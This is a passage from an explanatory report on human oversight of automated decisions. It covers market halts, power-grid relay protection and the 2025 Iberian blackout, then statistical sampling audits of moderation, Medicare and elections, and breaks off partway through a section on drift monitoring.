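A halt is useful only if stopping is safer than continuing. In a share market it usually is, because a company's business continues during a 15-minute pause in trading. Some people lose, such as an investor who needs cash that afternoon. Funds listed in New York that hold Korean shares can also keep trading while the Seoul market is closed, at prices that may drift from the value of those shares. On a power grid, by contrast, disconnecting equipment can cause the blackout that operators want to avoid.

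A halt also has to trigger before most of the damage is done. The market-wide breaker did not stop trading in the 2010 crash because, by that time of the afternoon, it required a 20% fall. The futures pause required a move of only half a percent. Such a sensitive trigger is acceptable when the pause lasts five seconds, but would not be if it closed the market for an hour, so a designer can combine a low trigger with a short pause and a higher trigger with a long one.

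Finally, people must be able to learn something while trading is stopped. The 2010 pause lasted five seconds, barely long enough for a person to read the alert. It gave other programs time to send orders, and people had exercised their control earlier, when CME set the rule. A fifteen-minute halt is long enough to call a trading desk, check whether an order was a mistake or read the news that caused the fall. It is less useful if the prices people need are missing, as they were for the funds in 2015.

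A timer is a reasonable way to end a market-wide halt, since thousands of investors have to agree on a price and nobody can certify that they are ready. It works poorly when a faulty program caused the halt, because the program will still be faulty when the time is up. A firm that has used its kill switch should therefore require a person to restart the program, as RTS 6 does for its repetition throttle. That person should be able to explain what went wrong before restarting it.

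## Automatic protection in power grids and what its operators control

A short circuit can send ten or more times the normal current through a power line, and a protective relay has to disconnect the line before the heat destroys equipment that takes months to replace. But the power the line was carrying immediately shifts to other lines, where it may cause more relays to trip. Engineers have to work out beforehand what each relay will do and how that will affect the others.

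### From a measurement to an open breaker

An overcurrent relay, one of the simplest kinds, works in four steps.

1. It measures the current, many times in each cycle of the alternating current. On a 50 Hz grid, a cycle lasts 20 milliseconds.
2. It compares the measurement with its setting, the current above which it assumes there is a fault.
3. It waits for a set delay. If the current falls below the setting in that time, the relay resets.
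4. It signals a breaker to open. This breaker is a large switch, the device after which stock exchanges named their trading halts.

The whole sequence typically takes less than a tenth of a second, but a deliberate delay usually extends it to a few tenths or longer.

The delay often depends on the size of the current, because a larger current does damage sooner. A common formula is the "standard inverse" curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC):

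t = TMS × 0.14 ÷ ((I ÷ Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the delay in seconds, I is the measured current, and Is is the current setting. TMS, the time multiplier setting, scales the whole curve. Suppose a line normally carries up to 400 amperes and an engineer sets Is at 500. A fault current of 5,000 amperes is ten times the setting. Ten to the power of 0.02 is about 1.047, so with a TMS of 0.1 the delay is 0.1 × 0.14 ÷ 0.047, or about 0.3 seconds.

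| Current as a multiple of the setting | Delay with TMS 0.1 | Delay with TMS 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.8 s | 7.7 s |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 5 | 0.43 s | 0.86 s |
| 10 | 0.30 s | 0.59 s |
| 20 | 0.23 s | 0.45 s |

Other relays measure voltage, frequency, or the difference between the current entering a piece of equipment and the current leaving it. An overvoltage relay, for example, disconnects a power plant if the voltage stays above a set level for a set time.

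### Coordination between relays

The two columns of delays show how engineers make relays act in the right order. Suppose relay A protects a street and relay B, closer to the power station, protects the district. A fault in the street sends the same 5,000 amperes past both. If A has a TMS of 0.1 and B has 0.2, A trips after 0.30 seconds, the current stops, and B resets. Only the street loses power. If A's breaker jams, B trips after 0.59 seconds and the whole district loses power, which is better than leaving the fault in place.

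If someone gives relay B the same time multiplier setting (TMS) as relay A, both trip together and the district loses power unnecessarily. B's setting is acceptable on its own, so an engineer would find the mistake only by comparing the two relays.

A correct setting can also become wrong when the grid around it changes. If a nearby power station closes and the fault current drops from 5,000 to 1,000 amperes, relay A takes 1 second to trip instead of 0.3.

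Engineers call a relay dependable if it trips for every fault it should, and secure if it never trips when it shouldn't. A more sensitive setting makes a relay more dependable but less secure, just as lowering a classifier's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Engineers generally favour dependability, because a fault that stays on the line can destroy equipment, while a needless trip usually only reduces spare capacity.

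### Load shedding and remedial action schemes

Some automatic protection defends the balance of the whole grid. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. For the first moments, before other generators respond, the speed of the drop on a 50 Hz grid is roughly

fall in Hz per second = 50 × lost generation ÷ (2 × H × capacity of running generators)

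A grid's inertia is the energy stored in its generators' spinning parts. H measures it as the number of seconds that energy could supply the generators' full output. If a grid with 30 GW of running generators and an H of 4 seconds loses 3 GW, its frequency falls from 50 Hz at about 0.6 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. If it falls much further, power stations start to disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid may collapse.

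Automatic load shedding prevents this by cutting off some customers. Relays might disconnect a tenth of demand at 49 Hz, another tenth at 48.8 Hz, and so on until supply and demand match. People decide beforehand what those frequencies are and which districts lose power at each one, because nobody could make those choices in 1.6 seconds.

A remedial action scheme responds to one event that engineers have studied in advance. Suppose a hydroelectric plant sends 2,000 MW to a city over two lines, each of which can carry 1,200 MW. If lightning disconnects one line, the other will overload. The scheme detects the loss and immediately disconnects 800 MW of the plant's generators. On a night when the plant produces only 1,000 MW, one line can carry all of it, so disconnecting generators would only do harm.

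An operator therefore arms the scheme when the flow is high and disarms it when the flow is low, although some schemes arm themselves. This divides the work unusually well, because the operator has minutes or hours to judge present conditions and the software only has to recognise the event. But an operator who forgets to arm the scheme leaves the line unprotected, so control room staff need to see whether it is armed and whether it should be.

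### Studies, tests and reviews

Most of the human work happens in offices and substations, long before or after a relay acts. Engineers model the grid, calculate the current that a fault at each point would produce, and choose settings that let the relays work together. Technicians then load the settings into the relays and test them.

WECC oversees the reliability of the Western Interconnection, the grid that serves western North America. For important lines, its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) recommends connecting the actual relay to a simulated grid, or testing the relays at both ends of a line at the same instant with clocks synchronised by satellite. The report also recommends using standard templates for settings, having a different person check the wiring, and comparing each relay's settings before and after maintenance. Technicians sometimes load temporary settings for a test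 and leave them in place, which an alarm in the control room can reveal.

After a relay has acted, people review what it did. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main grids. Under NERC's *PRC-004-6*, when a breaker opens in circumstances the standard lists, its owner has 120 days to determine whether the protection system misoperated. A misoperation is an unnecessary trip, a late trip or a failure to trip. Once the owner of the faulty protection finds a cause, it has 60 days to produce a plan to correct the problem or explain why it won't, according to *NSRF*, a compliance presentation (Giffin, 2024).

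FERC's *RD14-14-000 Order and 60-day comment request* describes an earlier version of the standard that also required the owner to consider whether the same problem could affect its equipment elsewhere. Knight Capital did not consider whether its 2011 test-data problem could occur elsewhere.

Relays act too quickly for engineers to intervene, but rarely enough that they can review every decision afterwards. WECC's figures imply about 4,700 protection operations in the Western Interconnection in 2024, or about 13 a day across a very large area.

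These reviews happen only after an event, so a relay with a bad setting can go unnoticed for years if no fault tests it. WECC therefore recommends checking the whole protection system after every operation, including successful ones, because a backup relay may have failed while the main one worked.

### How often protection misoperates

The standard measure is the number of misoperations divided by the number of operations. In the Western Interconnection, the rate was 4.55% in 2024, the lowest in five years. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% for the same year in the region covered by MRO, WECC's counterpart in the middle of the continent, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

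Incorrect settings caused 88 of the West's 214 misoperations in 2024, or 41%, while failures of the relays themselves caused 30. Although the system acts without people, human error was the largest cause of misoperations, at 57% when mistakes in logic, design and work on site are included. Most of these errors were in decisions made at a desk.

Misoperations from incorrect settings rose by a worrying 60%, from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, but the overall rate does not show this because misoperations from other causes declined. WECC suggests that this is because new digital relays have unfamiliar settings and experienced engineers are leaving.

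The rate also treats all misoperations alike. Of the 104 that WECC attributed to settings, logic or design in 2024, 95 were needless trips and only nine were late or missing ones. That fits the general preference for dependability. But in the last quarter of 2025, when WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, six were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, more than in a typical quarter. These are the most harmful kind. The dashboard still showed green, because the overall rate was 4.3%. (With so few operations, the difference from 4.55% could easily be chance.)

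NERC introduced an impact score in 2024 to measure severity. The highest score in the West over five years was 0.87 out of 1, for a relay whose incorrect setting made it trip too slowly during a transformer fault.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Shortly after 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026), it was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first that began with excessive voltage.

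Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. When the voltage is too high, grid operators connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

The trouble began with two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at Imperial College London, identifies the overlooked interaction between the oscillations and the rising voltage as the direct cause of the collapse.

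The collapse itself took about a minute and a half. The timeline is based on the panel's slides, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the trade publication Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
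| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:29 | Blackout |

Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. Most of its renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, as Spanish rules then provided, so their absorption fell when their output did. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption, and the plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 MVAr when it tripped. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused the next.

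### Unchecked settings and slow switching

Many power plants had protection settings that differed from the rules. Some overvoltage relays had thresholds below the required level, and some tripped instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Others measured the voltage inside the plant or its local network, which can differ from the voltage at the grid connection. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) notes that the panel could not explain every trip because some owners had no fault recordings.

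When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the 400 kV grid was 417.9 kV, according to Albustami and Taha. That is within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. An operator watching only the main grid's voltage would have had little reason to expect a trip.

Correct settings might have delayed the cascade, but they would not necessarily have prevented the blackout. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A plant could therefore comply and still disconnect almost as soon as the voltage passed the permitted maximum. The grid also needed a wider gap between that maximum and the voltage at which plants were allowed to disconnect.

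The usual preference for dependability also worked badly in Spain. A needless trip does little harm if the rest of the grid can absorb it, but each plant's relay protected that plant and made conditions worse for its neighbours. Plant owners have no reason to consider that harm when they choose a cautious threshold, so someone responsible for the whole grid has to check the settings.

The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations caused low voltage, and to reconnect them they had to decide which ones to use and then switch them by hand. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators were supplying.

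Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for power plants that failed to control voltage. The argument has some merit, since a reactor can only be connected or disconnected while a generator can adjust continuously, and the panel agreed that several conventional generators had not provided the expected support. But the panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and 42% of the reactor capacity was idle. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

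### Load shedding against the wrong threat

Automatic load shedding operated as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. By the time the frequency fell, excessive voltage was already causing power plants to disconnect.

Shedding load can raise the voltage, because the disconnected equipment stops absorbing reactive power and lines absorb less of it when they are lightly loaded. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the panel found that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with more inertia.

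The load-shedding relays would therefore have passed a test against their specification on the morning of the blackout. To find the weakness, reviewers would have had to ask which threats the specification left out, a question also missing from Knight Capital's compliance reviews.

### What the panel recommended

The panel recommended that grid operators check the protection settings of power plants and of the transformers and lines that connect them, including voltage thresholds and minimum delays. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that the checks should cover small generators connected to local networks. Grid operators should also investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator during normal operation. Such investigations would bring European practice closer to NERC's reviews and could expose a bad setting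 while the consequences are still small.

It also recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. This seems clearly right for a voltage rise that lasts less than a minute, but it adds settings that engineers could set incorrectly. A controller that reacts too quickly might disconnect reactors during the low point of an oscillation, as the operators did, or switch them in and out repeatedly. Engineers would have to choose its thresholds and delays with oscillations in mind, then review them as the grid changes.

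The panel also recommends that generators respond to voltage directly, that Spain keep to the 380 to 420 kV range, and that emergency plans be expanded to cover fast voltage changes. It recommends that load-shedding schemes avoid cutting off districts whose solar panels are sending power to the grid. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

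By the end of October 2026, Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 GW of Spain's renewable capacity to help control voltage, up from 10 GW three months earlier (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables*). A year and a half after the blackout, more than half of the 32.5 GW that could help had still not been enabled.

Red Eléctrica has also asked the government for more power to order the disconnection of plants that endanger the grid. El Día's *Red Eléctrica pide al Gobierno más poder* (2026) reports that plants' control centres would have to be able to carry out such an order in under a minute. An order like this might help against a plant that is causing oscillations, which can go on for several minutes. It would have been too slow for the cascade, because Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step only 22 seconds after the Granada trip.

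Albustami and Taha propose software that would let operators act earlier. For a possible event, such as a plant reducing its output, it calculates how close the voltage at each relay would come to the level at which the relay trips, then looks for a fast corrective action. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' time window. It has not been shown to work in a control room, and it needs the relays' settings or at least plausible limits for them. Grid operators would have to collect those settings anyway to carry out the panel's first recommendation.

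### Machine learning in live protection

As of 2026, machine learning appears to play little part in the decision to trip a breaker. Researchers have trained models to detect and locate faults, and utilities can use them to sort fault records, but live protection still relies mainly on fixed formulas and logic. The human errors in WECC's statistics are accordingly conventional ones, such as wrong settings and crossed wires.

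An engineer can use the IEC curve to calculate exactly how long a relay will wait at any current and check that the next relay will wait longer. This caution is reasonable because a trained model has no such formula, and the serious faults on which it most needs testing are rare. Using machine learning as a safety component in the electricity supply could also bring it under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. It would be easier to introduce for giving advice, such as suggesting settings or warning that an old one no longer suits the grid, because an engineer would have time to check the advice.

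## Estimating error rates from random samples of decisions

Engineers can examine every relay operation afterwards because a whole region of North America has only about 13 a day. TikTok's software takes about 1.4 million actions a day in the EU alone, too many for people to examine each one. In a sampling audit, people review a random sample of decisions to estimate the overall error rate.

### How many reviews are enough

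Suppose a share p of a system's decisions are wrong, and an auditor reviews n decisions chosen at random. The share of errors in the sample will usually be close to p. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. If the auditor will accept a margin of error e, the number of reviews needed is

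n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002², or about 9,500 reviews.

The formula does not include the total number of decisions, N. The total matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of it, in which case the auditor can divide n by 1 + (n − 1) ÷ N.

| Total decisions | Reviews needed |
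|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,900 |
| 100,000 | 8,700 |
| 1 million | 9,400 |
| 258.69 million | 9,500 |

The last row is the number of actions TikTok reported for half a year. At 30 seconds each, 9,500 reviews take about 79 hours, or two weeks' work for one person. Reviewing every action would take about 2,700 people.

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many reviews. The auditor also has to guess the error rate, p, beforehand. If the true rate turns out to be 3%, the same 9,500 reviews give a margin of 0.34 points.

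When a sample contains no errors, auditors use the rule of three: they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of decisions reviewed. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A sample of 300 with no errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of just under 1%, which at TikTok's volume would mean about 2.6 million wrongful actions.

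### Finding what the system missed

False negatives take much more work to count. If the platform in the earlier example, which leaves up 99.6% of posts, handled 100 million posts, it would leave up 99.6 million. If 140,000 of those broke the rules, a simple random sample of 10,000 posts left up would contain about 14 violations, and the estimated total would have a margin of error of about 73,000 either way.

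The auditor can get a better estimate through stratified sampling, which means using the classifier's scores to divide the cases into groups, called strata, and taking a separate random sample from each. The figures in this table are invented.

| Classifier's score | Posts left up | Violations among them | Posts reviewed | Violations expected in sample | Posts that each review represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
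| Below 0.1 | 95 million | 19,000 | 7,000 | 1.4 | 13,571 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 4 million | 40,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 600,000 | 81,000 | 1,000 | 135 | 600 |

The sample now contains about 156 violations instead of 14. That is 1.6% of the posts reviewed, eleven times the true rate, because the auditor looked where violations were common. To correct for this, the auditor counts each violation as many times as the number in the last column, which is one divided by the chance of picking that post. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. The margin of error falls to about 38,000. A simple random sample would need about 37,000 reviews to match it.

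An auditor can also skip the bands and let each post's chance of selection rise smoothly with its score. Either way, every post needs some chance of selection. In the lowest band, 7,000 reviews find only one or two violations, but an audit that left this band out would miss 19,000 violations, including all the confident errors that routing by uncertainty never sends to a reviewer. The lowest band also accounts for about two thirds of the remaining uncertainty (measured as variance), because each violation found there adds 13,571 to the estimate.

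### Combining machine labels with human ones

A second program, such as a language model, could label a million decisions as right or wrong for much less than people would charge. Its labels would contain mistakes, so an auditor could not simply count them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the machine's count. It produces valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how good the machine is. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate in this form:

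estimated rate = λ × machine's rate on the unreviewed cases + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on the reviewed cases

A label is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, and λ is the weight the auditor gives the machine.

Suppose the machine marks 3.0% of a million decisions as wrong. People review another 2,000, chosen at random, which the machine also labels. Both mark 38 as wrong, the people alone mark 6 more, and the machine alone marks 24 more. The people's rate is 2.2% and the machine's is 3.1%, so the machine overstates the rate by 0.9 points. With λ = 1, we subtract all 0.9 points from 3.0%, which gives an estimate of 2.1%.

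The human labels alone would have given a margin of 0.64 points. Adding the machine's labels at full weight reduces it to 0.54. The best weight λ for these data, about 0.61, reduces it to 0.45, as much as doubling the number of human reviews would. With a less accurate machine, full weight can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. That would have happened here if the people and the machine had disagreed about 60 of the 2,000 decisions instead of 30. A well-chosen λ prevents this by giving an inaccurate machine little weight.

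Two papers from 2026 make the method easier to use in an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning a study, including working out how many human labels it needs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites versions of the method for stratified samples and unequal chances of selection, so an auditor could combine machine labels with the score bands described above.

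The gain depends on the second program making different mistakes from the first. If both learned from similar data, the second may approve the decisions that the first got wrong. The estimate would still be sound, because the sample checked by people corrects it, but the auditor would have saved little work. The method also corrects the machine only towards the human labels, which may themselves be wrong.

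### When the reviewers make mistakes

Suppose that 1% of decisions are wrong, and that reviewers detect 95% of the errors but also flag 2% of correct decisions. In a sample of 10,000, they flag 95 of the 100 wrong decisions and 198 of the 9,900 correct ones. The apparent error rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and two thirds of the flagged decisions are correct. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

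Reviewer errors distort the count of false negatives even more. If 0.14% of the posts left up break the rules, the same reviewers would report about 2.1%, or 15 times the true rate.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists devised in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, works backwards from the apparent rate:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

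Here the corrected estimate is (2.93 − 2) ÷ (95 − 2), or 1%. The correction fails if the auditor has the reviewers' error rates slightly wrong. If the auditor believes that reviewers falsely flag 2.5% of correct decisions instead of 2%, the estimate falls to about 0.5%, and at 3% it falls below zero. Measuring a false-flag rate of 2% to within 0.1 points takes about 75,000 cases whose correct answers are already known, many more than the audit itself. The correction also widens the margin of error. With 9,500 reviews, the margin is about 0.36 points instead of 0.2, even when the reviewers' error rates are known exactly.

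A second review of the flagged cases, of which there are only 293 in the example, is often more practical. If a second person with the same error rates judged them independently, about 90 real errors and 4 false ones would remain, for an estimate of 0.94%. The second reviewer would probably share some of the first one's mistakes, because ambiguous cases confuse both, so the actual improvement would be smaller. It would also help to include some unflagged cases without telling the second reviewer which are which.

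### The Medicare sample

Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people and some people with disabilities, has one of the largest working audits of this kind. In its fee-for-service part, doctors, hospitals and suppliers send a claim for each service. Private contractors processed more than 1.1 billion claims in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a chapter of a report by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare. Software does most of the checking, using over 4.5 million rules about combinations and quantities of services. For example, it would reject a claim for trimming 13 toenails.

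The software that processes Medicare claims cannot determine whether the patient needed the treatment or whether the doctor's notes support the bill. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) therefore samples claims and compares them with medical records. CMS's *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2026) describes the procedure. A statistical contractor draws the sample from a database that contains each claim only once. The company that pays the claims processes them as usual during a waiting period and only then learns which ones were sampled, so it cannot take special care with them. A separate review contractor then requests the medical records and decides whether Medicare paid the right amount.

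For the 2025 fiscal year, reviewers examined 37,651 Medicare fee-for-service claims, or very roughly one in 30,000. CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) estimates from this sample that 6.55% of the money was paid improperly, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9% to 7.2%. Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026) reports a 2026 rate of 7.32%, or $33.96 billion. The rise of 0.77 points could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 0.9 points if the new estimate is about as precise as the old one.

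CMS had also permanently cut the audit's yearly sample from 50,000 claims to 37,500, starting with the 2025 figures, according to AAPC, a professional body for medical coders. The saving may be reasonable, but a cut of this size, on its own, widens the margin of error by about 15% and makes year-to-year changes harder to detect.

CMS stratifies its sample, with around 100 strata for most types of claim. For some services it divides the strata further using scores for individual providers, so that reviewers see more claims from providers likely to bill improperly. The raw results are therefore misleading. Reviewers found errors in about 17% of the sampled items under Part B, which includes doctors' services and laboratory tests, but CMS estimates that 8.4% of Part B payments were improper. The estimate corrects for the uneven sampling and is based on money instead of the number of items.

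The sample-size formula is also too optimistic when errors are measured in money, because a few expensive claims can dominate the result. Reviewers for CMS examined 8,650 claims for medical equipment and supplies, and the published estimate of improper payments is 24.1%, with an interval from 16.7% to 31.6%. A simple random sample of that size would have estimated the share of claims with errors to within about 0.9 points, and about 130 reviews would have been enough to match the width of the published interval.

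The definition of an error matters at least as much as the statistics. Missing or insufficient documents account for 65% of the improper payments in the 2025 figures. In some of these cases, the patient presumably received the treatment that Medicare paid for, but the doctor kept poor records. The other categories, such as unnecessary treatment and wrong codes, come to about 2.3% of all payments. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) stresses that neither number measures fraud. A fraudster with convincing paperwork could also pass the review.

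The review contractor can also make mistakes. A company that pays claims can dispute a finding, first with the reviewers and then before a CMS panel. But each company may dispute only two claims a month, so the 16 companies can dispute at most 384 a year. Doctors and hospitals can also appeal. Disputes and appeals mainly catch proper payments that reviewers marked as errors, since a doctor has no reason to appeal when a reviewer overlooks an overpayment.

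### Risk-limiting audits of elections

A Medicare audit produces an estimate, and officials then decide how to respond, whereas a risk-limiting audit of an election sets the response in advance. Officials read random samples of paper ballots by hand until they have strong enough evidence that the machine count gave the right winner. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine count. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

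The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. Suppose it is 5%, and the machines reported 55% for Alice and 45% for Bob. In a ballot-polling audit, officials start with the number 1. Each time they draw a ballot for Alice, they multiply by 0.55 ÷ 0.5, or 1.1. Each time they draw one for Bob, they multiply by 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. They stop when the product reaches 20, which is 1 ÷ 0.05. If Alice had really tied or lost, the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%, however many ballots they drew. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not limit the chance of error in this way if an auditor checks it after every batch and stops when it supports the reported result.

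A comparison audit needs fewer ballots, but the machine must have kept a record of how it read each one, so that officials can compare the paper with that record. Misreading one of Bob's votes as Alice's changes the margin by two votes, so to reverse a margin of m, the machine must have misread at least a fraction m ÷ 2 of the ballots. By the rule of three, a sample with no misreadings rules out that many misreadings once it contains about 3 ÷ (m ÷ 2), or 6 ÷ m, ballots.

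| Winner's margin | Ballot polling (average) | Comparison, if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 610 | 60 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 0.2% | 1.5 million | 3,000 |

These figures assume two candidates, a 5% risk limit and, for ballot polling, a correct machine count. Georgia counted all of its roughly 5 million presidential ballots by hand in 2020 because the margin was only about 12,000 votes, and a ballot-polling audit might have needed a sample of around a million ballots. The hand count confirmed the winner.

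A risk-limiting audit checks only whether the voting machines got the winner right. It does not estimate how many ballots they misread, so a machine that misread 1% of the ballots at random would usually pass if the margin was wide. The audit also relies on the paper ballots being intact. If someone has removed or replaced ballots, officials will confirm the wrong result.

Other organisations could make the same kind of commitment in advance. A platform could promise to sample its removals until there is strong evidence that fewer than 2% are wrong. If that evidence does not appear, it could commit to raising the classifier's threshold or suspending the classifier, instead of doing a full count. Committing in advance would give managers less room to explain away a bad result.

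### What the estimate leaves undone

Reviewing a sample does not correct the errors outside it. If 1% of TikTok's 258.69 million actions were wrong, reviewing 9,500 of them would find about 95 mistakes, and about 2.6 million posts or accounts would remain wrongly restricted. The estimate helps the affected users only if somebody acts on it, for example by finding that most of the mistakes came from one rule and reversing every decision made under it.

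Errors involving money can sometimes be corrected without identifying each one. MedPAC reports that CMS plans to extrapolate from audits of private Medicare insurers to recover an estimated total of overpayments. That may be fair to taxpayers, since an insurer's overpayments add up to a single debt. This method would not work for wrongly removed posts, because a platform has to know which posts to restore.

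Small groups need their own samples. If 1% of a platform's decisions concern posts in a particular language, a sample of 9,500 contains about 95 of them, and even if all 95 were correct, the error rate in that language could still be about 3%. To get the precision of the full sample in each of the EU's 24 official languages, a platform would need about 228,000 reviews. At 30 seconds each, these would take two or three people half a year, a workload that does little to justify publishing only an overall average, as platforms often do.

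Auditors review random samples of decisions from each state in Medicaid, the US health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. CMS divides the states into three groups and measures one group a year, according to its *2025 Medicaid & CHIP Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2026). KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation's lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026) gives Oklahoma's latest rate as 0.15%, against a national average of 6.12%. Auditors had reviewed 288 claims and 125 eligibility decisions, and found one claim in error. If the claims are treated as a simple random sample, one error in 288 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.6%. Oklahoma's rate is probably well below the national average, but the sample is too small to show that it is as low as 0.15%.

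An estimate also applies only to the system and period sampled. The audit did not cover Oklahoma's later move of many patients to private insurers. KGOU reports that the state's attorney general is investigating how the Medicaid agency handled alleged fraud, after the agency uncovered a crime ring believed to have fraudulently enrolled thousands of people.

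## Monitoring decision streams for change

An audit's estimate can be out of date the day after the audit ends if the company updates its software or users start posting different things. Hourly audits would cost too much, but between audits staff can look for changes in numbers the system already produces. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people study combined data from many decisions, often over days or weeks, to prevent future harm.

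### What people can watch before they know the right answers

Suppose a platform's classifier checks 10,000 comments an hour and normally blocks 2% of them. Before anyone knows which decisions were correct, staff can see several proxy indicators, which are numbers that tend to change when the error rate changes but do not measure it.

The simplest measure to monitor is the action rate, such as the share of comments that a moderation system blocks. If it jumps from 2% to 6%, something has changed, but staff can't tell from the rate alone whether the system is correctly blocking a wave of spam or wrongly blocking comments after a faulty update.

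The distribution of scores can reveal changes that have not reached the threshold. Imagine that last month 90% of comments scored below 0.3, 8% scored between 0.3 and the threshold of 0.8, and 2% scored above it. This month the shares are 85%, 13% and 2%. The block rate is the same, but the number of doubtful comments has risen by more than 60%. Engineers often summarise such a change with the population stability index (PSI), which adds up one term for each band of scores:

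PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The PSI here is only about 0.03, and a common rule of thumb is to ignore anything below 0.1, so the bands are worth checking too. Other measures respond to different changes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies, one of which compared several measures of how far two distributions differ. In that study, one measure gave an early indication of change, while another built up steadier evidence of lasting deterioration.

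Staff can also watch the input mix, such as the languages and lengths of the comments. A change in this mix, called data drift, may mean that the classifier is receiving cases unlike its training data or that a data feed has broken. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input, as when a harmless phrase becomes a slur. It is harder to notice because the input mix, scores and block rate can all stay the same, which is one reason to collect information from outside the software too. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which drew on focus groups with 37 practitioners in seven organisations, concluded that effective monitoring also needs facts about customers and outcomes.

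Complaints and reversals are more direct evidence of errors. If reviewers used to reverse 10% of the blocks that users appealed and now reverse 30%, the classifier has probably become worse, unless the reviewers have changed their standards. But appeals arrive late and reveal little about false negatives. Their number also depends on how easy it is to complain, so a simpler form could suddenly double it.

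### A control chart for the block rate

The block rate varies a little by chance even when nothing has changed. A control chart plots it over time, with limits that chance alone rarely crosses. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits for a proportion:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

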